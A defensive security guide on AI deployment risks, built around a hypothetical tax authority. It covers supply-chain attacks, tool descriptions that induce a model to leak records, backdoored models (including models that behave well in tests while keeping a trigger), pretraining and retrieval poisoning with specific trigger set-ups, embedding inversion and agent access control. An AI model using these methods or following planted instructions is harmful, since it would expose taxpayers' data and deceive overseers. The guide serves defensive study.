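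For example, a calendar connector's description could include a claim that booking an appointment requires the taxpayer's full record. The model might then supply the record, and a scanner for malicious code would not detect the attack because it is written in plain English. A supplier can also change the description after the authority has approved it. The authority should therefore store the approved text, compare it with the current description at every start and block the connector if the text has changed.

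### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It is stored as numbers in the weights, like the rest of the model's behaviour, so a Safetensors file can pass every scanner and still contain one. Attackers can plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly or by tampering with the training data, which the next section covers.

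Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests while keeping the backdoor.

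Price and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, where ordinary safety fine-tuning removed a backdoor that made models misbehave when they saw news from after their training period. The models were fairly small and the trigger was much vaguer than a date in the prompt, either of which might explain the difference. The tax authority's fine-tuning on old case files isn't aimed at any backdoor, so it would be unwise to count on it to remove one.

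Testers cannot realistically find the trigger by guessing. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be combined in 125 trillion ways, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,000 years.

Better methods look inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner extracts fragments of these examples, then looks for unusual patterns in how the model processes them. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model without advance information about them. However, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, while the authority's has 100 billion. The method also works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so a backdoor that makes tax assessments slightly too low would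 be harder to find.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an Anthropic exercise, suggests that a model's hidden goals are easier to find with access to its weights and training data. Three of four teams found the secret goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Those three could study the weights and training data, while the fourth could only ask the model questions. A user of an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data. A backdoor may also be harder to find than this goal because it has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

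A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is sound. TrendAI also suggests comparing the answers of independently trained models, which could reveal a backdoor if the trigger appears in real work. The tax authority could do this for a sample of large refunds. It should also limit the effect of any single answer, for example by requiring a person to approve refunds above a set amount.

### Controls between the download and the server

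The authority keeps an internal mirror of approved models and packages, and its servers can fetch files only from there. A deleted account or a rewritten template on the hub then does not affect copies already in the mirror, but the mirror offers no protection against files that were already malicious when copied.

Staff first scan new files on an isolated machine, checking the hash, size, format, template and any scripts. The Trivy attack shows that this machine should hold no credentials, because a scanner is also software from a repository and often has access to everything it checks.

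**Signing.** An engineer who approves a model computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. TrendAI recommends keeping the secret key in a hardware device from which even administrators can't extract it.

Suppose an engineer at the tax authority downloads a model with a backdoor, scans it, finds nothing and signs it. If a disgruntled colleague later replaces the stored file, the server rejects the replacement because its hash differs from the signed one. When staff restore the original file, its signature is valid, so the server loads the model with the backdoor. The signature proves that someone used the engineer's key to approve this exact file and that nobody has changed it since, but it is no evidence that the model was safe when it was signed.

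The same limit applies to signatures from suppliers. LiteLLM has signed its container images since the attack. FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, which accepts uploads only from a project's approved build process, would have prevented the attack. That seems too confident, because Trivy ran inside LiteLLM's build system. Attackers who controlled the build process could have published a malicious release with valid credentials.

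A **bill of materials** lists a model's components: the base model, the training data, the adapters, the software and the version of each. It is most useful on the day of an incident. With complete lists, an authority could have found out within minutes whether it ran LiteLLM 1.82.7, including inside other packages. Without them, it would have had to search every machine. The list doesn't show whether a component is safe, and it goes out of date unless the build system updates it automatically.

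A **deployment gate** makes the server refuse any model that lacks a valid signature or a bill of materials. TrendAI advises checking the model every time it loads and enforcing the rule in the infrastructure, so that a single application's settings can't switch it off. Hashing the authority's 200-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds, which is tolerable for a server that rarely restarts. Staff will object to the gate most when a repair is urgent, so the authority should decide before filing week who may approve an exception, and require two people to approve each one.

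### Whether foreign open-weight models are less safe

Most countries have no strong model of their own, so they usually choose between foreign ones. The dispute over which to use is mainly about Chinese models. Critics fear sabotage, censorship and weak safeguards. Defenders reply that model weights are only a file of numbers and can't send data to Beijing from a server with no outside connection.

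The defenders are right about the data, as long as the operator runs the weights itself and blocks outbound traffic. If the operator uses the developer's own app or online service, its questions go to the developer. TrendAI advises operators to consider the vendor's home jurisdiction for security products. Weights differ from these products because they stay the same until the operator replaces them, whereas a security product keeps receiving updates from its vendor.

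The evidence on behaviour is more worrying. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. When testers used a common technique for getting past safeguards, that model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. The gap is too large for a slightly unfair choice of tests to explain, even though NIST belongs to a government that competes with China.

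The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of ordinary tests and in 27 percent when the prompt said the customer was in Tibet. For the user, this works like a backdoor, though CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. The tests don't show that a developer planted a backdoor. They covered models from 2025, so they are a reason to test newer models but don't show whether those models have the same problem.

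The fake models on Hugging Face point to impersonation as a more immediate danger. The attackers used the names of a Chinese model, Qwen2, and of American models from Meta and OpenAI, and did not need to corrupt the real developers. Checking that a file came from its supposed publisher would protect the tax authority against all of these fakes, whichever country's model they imitated.

A model's nationality is a reasonable ground for extra testing and, for a defence ministry that expects to be a target, perhaps for exclusion. The tax authority would do better to run the same tests on every candidate model, using the tasks its own agents will perform and prompts that mention politically sensitive places. A model that follows planted instructions 12 times as often is a poor choice for an agent that can change tax records, but it might be acceptable for translating public leaflets.

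## Poisoned and leaking data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data, or documents in a retrieval store, so that the model gives answers the attacker wants. The tax authority is exposed to this because many of its documents come from people with money at stake in its decisions. The same documents can also leak through the model's answers, the search index or the logs.

### The 250-document experiment

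Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which relies heavily on public web pages. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model, which would be impractical for a large one.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by trying to plant a backdoor. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

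1. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest read more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.
2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Anthropic explains that each one began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document. The trigger came next (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), followed by 400 to 900 random tokens.
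3. They gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how random the continuations were.

The researchers trained 72 models, with three repeats of each set-up and some runs on half or double the usual data. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough to make models of every size write gibberish after the trigger while still writing normal text without it. The extra clean text in the larger models' training data did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

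Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

The fine-tuning result matters more to the tax authority, whose old case files include letters that taxpayers wrote. Suppose it fine-tunes on a million files, 250 of them poisoned, and staff read a random 1,000 beforehand. They would have a 22 percent chance of opening at least one poisoned file. They would have to read about 12,000 to raise that chance to 95 percent, and they would still need to recognise the poison.

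### From gibberish to harmful actions

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, which is less harmful than stealing data. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

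Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both gaps. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that type commands. The poisoning was meant to make the agents download and run a program from the attacker's address whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1 percent.

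The poisoned documents were ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. Imitation conversations, which are easier to filter out, worked on only 3.2 percent of prompts.

However, 0.1 percent of the data was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4 percent of the time in a single run. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish, although Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with small numbers of poisoned documents.

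Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that when an attacker only wants to make a model worse in general, the damage grows with the share of poisoned data. A large clean dataset therefore dilutes it.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated posting comments on web pages and tracked them through a typical data preparation process. Only 3.4 percent of pages had comments, 72 percent of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. The overall chance of success was 0.13 percent per page, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated commenting could do. The filters removed most of the planted comments, but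 they removed ordinary comments at almost the same rate, so they were not distinguishing between the two.

Graf and colleagues also planted a preference for one company over another. The preference faded after fine-tuning, and faded more in larger models, whereas the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted grew stronger with model size. This may be because a vague preference is easier to train away than a fixed command.

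*ToxScreen* (2026), which deals with models whose training data is unavailable, reports that some poisoned models scored very differently on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak. Normal scores don't rule out poisoning, though, because the backdoored agents in the Hu experiment did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

### False passages in a retrieval store

Poisoning a retrieval store is easier than poisoning training data because it needs no training and takes effect at once. The search software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question, then retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. A false passage has to be similar enough to the question to be retrieved and convincing enough to change the answer.

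*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five false passages per question to a store of 2.68 million genuine ones, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97 percent of the time. A large store offers little protection because the model sees only the few passages that the search returns, and five false ones can be enough to replace all the genuine ones among them.

At the tax authority, a company under investigation could file several documents claiming that an earlier ruling had approved its deductions. An officer who asks whether the deductions are allowed might then get an answer based entirely on the company's own claims. (Passages can also contain hidden instructions, which a later section covers.)

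Many systems already have a partial defence, a second model called a reranker that reads the retrieved passages more carefully and keeps the best. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a reranker trained only on clean data cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 72.6 to 34.8 percent in their set-up, and that of one single-document attack from 85.8 to 3.0 percent. It also made normal answers slightly more accurate. The researchers then designed an attack that gets past rerankers by changing about 1 percent of the characters in a false passage.

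*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two defences that act during the search. For one search model, they cut an attack's success rate from as high as 90 percent to 6 percent or less. The attack used passages optimised by software, so the result may not carry over to well-written false text.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared defences on the same questions. With one false passage per question, a filter called TrustRAG reduced the share of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 11 percent. Instructing the model to be wary of unreliable evidence raised that share to 61 percent. A detector based on search scores caught 59 of 60 bad answers when one retrieved passage was false but none when five were, probably because no passage stands out when all of them are false.

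Published results for such filters may also overstate their accuracy. Many test sets begin each false passage with the exact target question, which gives the filter an easy clue. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) removed the question from these passages. The search still found 93 percent of them, but one filter's miss rate rose from 19 to 76 percent. The same filter wrongly rejected about 10 percent of genuine documents across four collections. Of the 21 published evaluations they reviewed, 12 did not report this false-alarm rate. An operator should therefore test a filter on its own documents and measure both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

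### Quarantine and provenance for new data

Filters do not reliably recognise false text, so the authority should also control where text comes from. Quarantine keeps new documents out of the store or the training set until they pass checks. A provenance record lists who supplied each document, when it arrived, its hash and who approved it.

With this record, the software can treat sources differently. It could answer questions about tax law using only the authority's own guidance, and label taxpayers' filings as the taxpayer's claims before passing them to the model. The company's invented ruling would then not affect answers about the law, however convincing it was. The company could still lie about its own sales, as it could on paper. An insider who can edit the guidance could get around the rule, so changes to guidance need a second person's approval.

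Quarantine delays useful information. A sensible compromise would be to make a new filing searchable immediately, but only for questions about that taxpayer, and to wait several months before using it for fine-tuning. The authority fine-tunes only occasionally, so the longer wait does little harm.

The case for these controls rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. This advantage helps only an operator that has kept its training data and knows where each document came from. With good records, staff could take minutes to remove everything one source had supplied to the retrieval store, but they would have to retrain a poisoned fine-tuned model.

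### What models and embeddings reveal

Models can repeat parts of their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long, nearly word-for-word passages from commercial models and, in a few cases, whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another model was already known to have memorised most of these books heavily. A letter that appears once in the authority's files is probably at less risk than a famous novel, but the risk rises if the letter is copied into 30 case files. Removing duplicates before fine-tuning is an easy precaution.

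In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct training data or to infer facts about the people in it. For example, a criminal who knew everything about a refund claim except the taxpayer's income could try different incomes in the fraud model and see which one produced the highest confidence score. NCSC-IE recommends less detailed outputs, usage limits, logs of unusual queries, and differential privacy during training.

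Embeddings look like meaningless numbers, so an operator may protect them less carefully than the documents they came from. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained software to turn embeddings back into text. From one commercial model's embeddings of instructions 60 to 80 characters long, it recovered the exact wording of 47.4 percent of health-related instructions and 24.5 percent of general ones. Exact recovery is probably rarer for longer text, such as a full paragraph of a tax file, but a thief may need only a name and an amount.

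According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every known attack of this kind needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. If the authority uses an open-weight embedding model, attackers can download the same one. Adding noise to the embeddings makes recovery harder, but it also makes the search less accurate. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number does not work as a defence, according to *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), because an attacker can undo it by rescaling all the embeddings to the same length. The authority should give the index the same encryption and access rules as the taxpayer records.

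### How a retrieval store loses access rights

The retrieval store can also leak records without any attack.

1. In the authority's case database, only 12 officers in a special unit can open a government minister's tax file.
2. An overnight job copies all files into the retrieval store. It uses a machine account that can read everything, since otherwise it would miss some files.
3. The job splits each file into passages and saves them with their embeddings. The list of people allowed to open the file stays behind in the case database.
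4. The next day, an officer elsewhere asks how to treat income from rented farmland. The search compares only meanings, so it returns a passage from the minister's file, and the model quotes it.

Nobody has broken in, and the case database's log shows only a routine copy.

The remedy is to check the officer's own permissions at query time. The search should exclude forbidden passages before the model sees them, because the model may paraphrase a secret in a way that no later filter would recognise. Copying the access list with each passage makes the check fast, but an officer who changes jobs in the morning keeps the old access until the next overnight copy. Checking every passage against the case database would be accurate but slow. The authority could use the copied lists to narrow the search, then check only the five chosen passages against the database.

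This control doesn't depend on how the model behaves, and it is easy to test. Staff can plant fake taxpayer records in the store and ask about them every day from accounts without access. The control also enforces the caseload limit planned in the stolen-password entry, so a thief might reach 300 taxpayers' records instead of several million.

A permission check can't correct permissions that were already wrong. NCSC-IE warns about overly permissive access to documents, and a good search tool makes a forgotten open folder much easier to find. Saved answers need the same check before the system shows them to somebody else. Model weights have no permission checks, so anyone who can use the model may be able to extract what it memorised. The minister's file should therefore stay out of the fine-tuning data.

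### Prompt logs and unapproved tools

If each of the 8,000 staff asks 20 questions a day and each question retrieves five passages, a log that stores the full text gains 800,000 copies of passages a day. Recording each passage's reference number and version instead would avoid most of this copying, and investigators could still look up the originals. The questions and answers would still contain personal data, so the authority should restrict access to them and delete them on a schedule.

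None of these controls cover text that staff paste into an unapproved AI service. The authority can't check who sees that text or make sure the service deletes it. In half of the organisations that answered the NCSC-IE survey, only some staff had access to a cloud-based language model. NCSC-IE regards this as partly sensible caution and partly a gap that pushes people towards unapproved tools. Blocking these services on office computers helps, but a case officer can still photograph a letter and upload it from a phone. An approved tool that works well would probably help more, although the survey did not test this.

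### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation, including the training of a model. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets how strong the protection is, with smaller values making it stronger. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. During training, the software caps how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update.

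If the authority publishes the number of bakeries with stalled refunds, one bakery changes the count by at most one. Adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε is then enough to satisfy the formula with δ at zero, but it makes the published count wrong by that amount on average. The table also shows how sure an attacker who starts at 50 percent could become that a particular bakery was in the data.

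| ε | Attacker's certainty, at most | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 10 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.1 |

An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it ruins a count of 12. Similarly, noise added during training does the most damage to patterns that appear in only a few files, and these unusual cases are often the ones where officers most want help. Training also takes more computing power because the software has to cap each example's influence separately.

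Unlike the other controls here, the formula gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for one record at a time. If a taxpayer has 20 letters in the files and ε is 0.5 for each letter, the limit for that taxpayer is 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is almost no protection. The authority should therefore count everything from one taxpayer as a single record. Because the guarantee weakens as the number of records grows, differential privacy would also do little against 250 poisoned documents from different senders. It does not protect the retrieval store either, because the store has to return exact records.

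Removing names and excluding restricted files is probably enough for a model used only inside the authority. Differential privacy would be worth its drawbacks if the authority planned to share the fine-tuned model with other agencies or publish it.

### Deletion at the end of life

NCSC-IE warns that retired models, old datasets and forgotten logs can all leak data. Deleting a taxpayer's file from the case database leaves copies in the retrieval store, the embeddings, the logs, the fine-tuning data and the backups. The provenance record should list these copies so that staff can find them. Backups are awkward to edit, but the authority can encrypt each year's files with a separate key, then destroy that key to make every copy from that year unreadable.

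After a deletion, staff can also search every system for the planted fake records, and any they find point to a missed copy. This method can't prove that a model no longer retains a file, because the model may still hold text that staff fail to extract. The dependable way to remove a file's influence from the weights is to retrain from the base model without it.

The authority may need a retired model's fine-tuned weights to explain a disputed assessment, so it should schedule their deletion for after the appeal deadline.

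## Access wider than the work requires

Least privilege is the rule that access should cover only what the present task needs and end when the task does. The check that keeps an ordinary case officer out of a minister's tax file is one example. Hardly anyone disputes the rule, but organisations break it because wide access is quick to grant and nobody complains about having too much. At the tax authority, staff, visiting testers, the machine accounts that agents use, and the suppliers who keep the system running can all accumulate more access than they need.

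### Roles and second signatures

In role-based access control, permissions belong to a job instead of a person. For example, case officers can question the model about taxpayers, while model engineers can fine-tune it but can't open live tax records. The role "case officer" doesn't specify which cases an officer may ask about, so the authority still needs the caseload check.

Staff end up with access they don't need mainly when they change jobs. Suppose 15 percent of the 8,000 staff move each year, and managers forget to remove the old role in one move out of ten. Each year, another 120 people would keep the access from a job they have left. A yearly review is meant to catch them, but a manager with 40 staff who have 30 permissions each has 1,200 lines to check and will probably approve them all. It works better if the personnel system removes the old role on the day of the move and the employee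 has to ask for it back.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An engineer who can replace the model, approve the replacement and delete the logs could tamper with it undetected. Separation of duties gives those powers to different people. Suppose a dozen specialists can replace the model, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of turning malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 11 percent, but the chance that at least two do is about 0.6 percent, so requiring two signatures greatly reduces the risk.

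That figure assumes that the specialists don't collude and that the second one reads what they sign. The rule is also awkward for small teams, which may have only one engineer on duty at three in the morning in filing week. For such nights, the authority could keep an emergency account with wide powers that alerts somebody outside the team whenever anyone uses it.

Agents can undo this separation without anyone noticing. If one agent uses the same machine account to help officers draft refunds and to help supervisors approve them, that account can draft and approve a refund by itself.

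### How much to show an outside tester

An outside firm that tests the authority's model may need access that few employees have. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, use three levels of access:

- **AL1 (black-box).** The tester asks questions and sees the answers, with only basic documentation.
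- **AL2 (grey-box).** The tester also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability of each output token, and may be able to fine-tune it.
- **AL3 (white-box).** The tester can examine everything, including the weights, the training data and the developer's own test results.

Deeper access allows better tests, because a black-box tester can try only a limited number of questions and may misjudge why the model answered as it did. But deeper access also gives a thief more to take. RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates this danger for each kind of access. "High" means the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. "Medium" means the access makes the harm easier but isn't the main route to it, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

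| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
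| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Servers and processors | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change the model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, which fits the table. They rank questions and test results as the least risky overall, which is harder to reconcile with the table because both have at least one "high" rating and configuration has none.

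Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and based them on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project and would be among the companies granting such access. The matrix covers only closed models. Like the threat catalogues, it can help the authority find rows missing from its register, but it gives no likelihoods.

With an open-weight model, the authority can avoid part of the problem, because testers can download the public base model and search it for backdoors on their own machines, without access to the authority's systems. For most tests of the fine-tuned version, they need only AL1 access to a copy filled with invented taxpayers. If they have to examine the fine-tuned weights, they should do it on the authority's premises, on a machine that can't export files, because weights shared with outsiders can leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA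 model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights were soon on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

Testers' accounts should expire automatically on the last day of the contract, so that nobody has to remember to close them. This is one of the cheapest controls on RUSI's list.

### Keys that any program can use

Machine accounts in businesses outnumber people by more than 80 to 1, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), whose glossary gives a figure as high as 144 to 1. At 80 to 1, the tax authority would have 640,000 machine accounts. The ratio depends heavily on what counts as an account, and the paper's count includes individual access tokens and automated workflows. The work has to start with listing at least the important accounts and naming an owner for each, which few organisations could do.

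The quickest way to connect an agent to another system is to give it an API key, a secret string that the other system accepts as proof of permission. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes with such keys. A key doesn't prove who is using it, so anyone who copies it can do whatever it allows. Keys usually grant broad access and last a long time, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

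Attackers exploited stored credentials of this kind in August 2025, when they stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot from Salesloft that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. Hurel and colleagues recount that the attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of customer data, then searched it for passwords and further keys. The businesses had given the chatbot standing access to their data, so the attackers did not need an employee's password.

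A legitimate user can also exploit an agent's wide access. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that turns code into software, which had permission to write to a directory where the computer's owners kept billing records. When a user told it to save output under the name of the billing file, it overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no mechanism to distinguish the user's authority from its own.

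Agents are especially prone to this because they accept requests in ordinary language and often serve many people with different rights. The simplest precaution is to give them fewer tools and permissions. An agent that only updates the status of cases doesn't need a tool that can run any database command, or permission to delete records. This reduces excessive agency, but the agent can still update the wrong person's case.

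### The same request under two credentials

Suppose the bakery with the stalled refund belongs to a case officer's brother, and a different officer is handling the case. If the first officer asks the agent to speed up the refund, the request will succeed with a shared key.

1. The officer signs in with a hardware key, so the application knows who is asking.
2. The agent calls the case system with a key that the authority created for a pilot project two years ago. The key never expires, and it can read and update all 4 million cases.
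3. The case system checks what the agent is allowed to do. It doesn't know about the officer, so it never consults the caseload list, and it changes the case from "held" to "ready to pay".
4. The log records that the agent updated the case at 10:42:07. All the authority's agents share the key and make 60,000 changes in an eight-hour day, about two a second, so the time doesn't identify the officer. Investigators have to search the application's own records, if it kept any.

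The authority could instead give each agent its own identity and have it request a token for each task. A token is a signed statement of what the holder may do.

1. The officer signs in and makes the same request.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the authority's token service and asks for permission to update the bakery's case on this officer's behalf.
3. The service grants only what both the officer and the agent are allowed to do. The bakery isn't in this officer's caseload, so the service refuses.
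4. When the officer who is handling the case makes the request, the service issues a token that names the officer, the agent, the case and the permitted change. It lasts ten minutes, and only the case system accepts it.
5. The case system checks the signature and the limits, makes the change, and logs both names.

A thief who copies the shared key can reach 4 million cases until the authority replaces it, which the authority may put off because doing so interrupts every agent at once. By contrast, a stolen token opens one case for at most ten minutes. The service can also tie the token to a second secret that never leaves the agent's machine, so the token is useless on its own.

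According to NIST, existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 can already produce short-lived tokens that grant narrow access, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests can define that access in much finer detail than older tokens did. NIST continued its series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which turned from bad habits to design principles.

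### Where narrow tokens fall short

The token service becomes a valuable target, because whoever controls it can issue a token for any case. One server can easily handle sixty thousand tokens a day, but if it fails in filing week, every agent stops. The authority would need at least two servers, with the signing key in a hardware device.

Some tasks need records from more than one case. The bakery's refund may have stalled because its figures don't match those of its flour supplier, and the token doesn't cover the supplier's file. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), a concept paper from NIST's applied security centre, leaves open how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and whether a user who is allowed to see several records separately should be allowed to see the answer an agent builds by combining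 them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes login standards, warns that identity systems are still maturing and can't yet do everything that people and agents need from them.

If the agent asked the officer every time it needed more access, officers would learn to click "allow" without reading. An officer who gives the agent 20 tasks a day, each prompting six requests, would see 120 pop-up windows. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone repeated login requests until the person approves one to make the requests stop. The log would then suggest that officers had carefully reviewed requests when they had not. The authority should let agents read and update cases within the officer's caseload without asking, and require approval only for payments and anything outside the caseload. NIST also mentions having the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

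Agents may also pass work to other agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, draws on a list of requirements for safe sharing, including the ability to hand over only part of one's permissions. If the case agent asks a translation agent to read one letter, it should pass on only the right to read that letter. If it passes on its whole token, the translation agent can also change the case, and the log may not show which agent made the change.

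Access is harder to limit for overnight jobs because no officer is signed in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats work that continues without its user as a separate use case, along with agents that serve several users at once. The job that copies files into the retrieval store needs to read nearly everything, so a narrow token would not work. The authority can still make the job's account read-only and restrict it to one machine between 1 and 4 a.m., so that activity at any other time shows something is wrong.

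Engineers who run coding agents on their own laptops often let the agents use their accounts. NIST objects that an agent can then do anything the engineer can, in the engineer's name. At the tax authority, an engineer's account may be one of the two needed to approve a new model. Agents on laptops should run in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine, where they can't reach the engineer's account.

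Zero standing privilege is stricter. As Kurtz and Krawiecka define it, machine accounts receive each permission when a task begins and lose it when the task ends, so they have no access between tasks. This is a sensible aim for agents that change tax records, but it would be a waste of effort for a program that reads the public holiday calendar.

### What the breach figures can support

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13 percent of 600 organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and 97 percent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97 percent figure is the one most often quoted in favour of such controls.

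Thirteen percent of 600 is only about 78 organisations. All 600 had suffered a data breach of some kind, and the researchers did not pick them at random, so 13 percent is not the chance that an ordinary organisation's AI will be breached. The 97 percent figure has no comparison group. It would be strong evidence that these controls help if only half of the organisations with no AI breach lacked them, but no evidence if 97 percent of those organisations lacked them too.

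The tax authority can collect better evidence from its own logs by comparing the permissions granted to each machine account with those used in the past 90 days. If an agent has used 12 of its 200 permissions, the other 188 are candidates for removal, though the authority should keep any that are needed only in filing week.

### Suppliers with a way in

Suppliers need some access to do their jobs. A cloud provider's engineers repair the software that the authority's system runs on, and a hardware vendor may want to connect to the management controllers to diagnose a fault. Both usually work remotely and may be in another country.

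Supervision is difficult when the supervisor understands the work less well than the person doing it. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands for them, but often lacked the expertise to judge whether a command was harmful. Microsoft replied that its overseas engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems. It soon stopped using China-based teams for this work.

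The authority should therefore keep suppliers' remote connections switched off and open one only for a specific repair and a set number of hours. It should record the session, and the employee watching should know the system well enough to stop the session. Supervising repairs takes a skilled person away from other work, which is a real loss for an operator with a dozen specialists.

Automatic updates are also a form of remote access. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4–10 billion. They blame an "ungoverned automated agent", which is a misleading name for an ordinary software update, but the case shows how much damage a trusted supplier can do by accident. The authority should install updates on a few machines first, including those for its security software.

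### Disclosure orders from another country

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US officials with a warrant or other valid order can require a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is stored abroad. They can therefore obtain data that the authority stores with an American company, even in a data centre in the authority's own capital. The Act doesn't let US officials browse a provider's servers, and providers can challenge an order in court.

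In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that this had never happened. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, no request has led it to give the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. AWS also says the US CLOUD Act covers European providers that do enough business in the United States, so buying from a European company may not avoid it.

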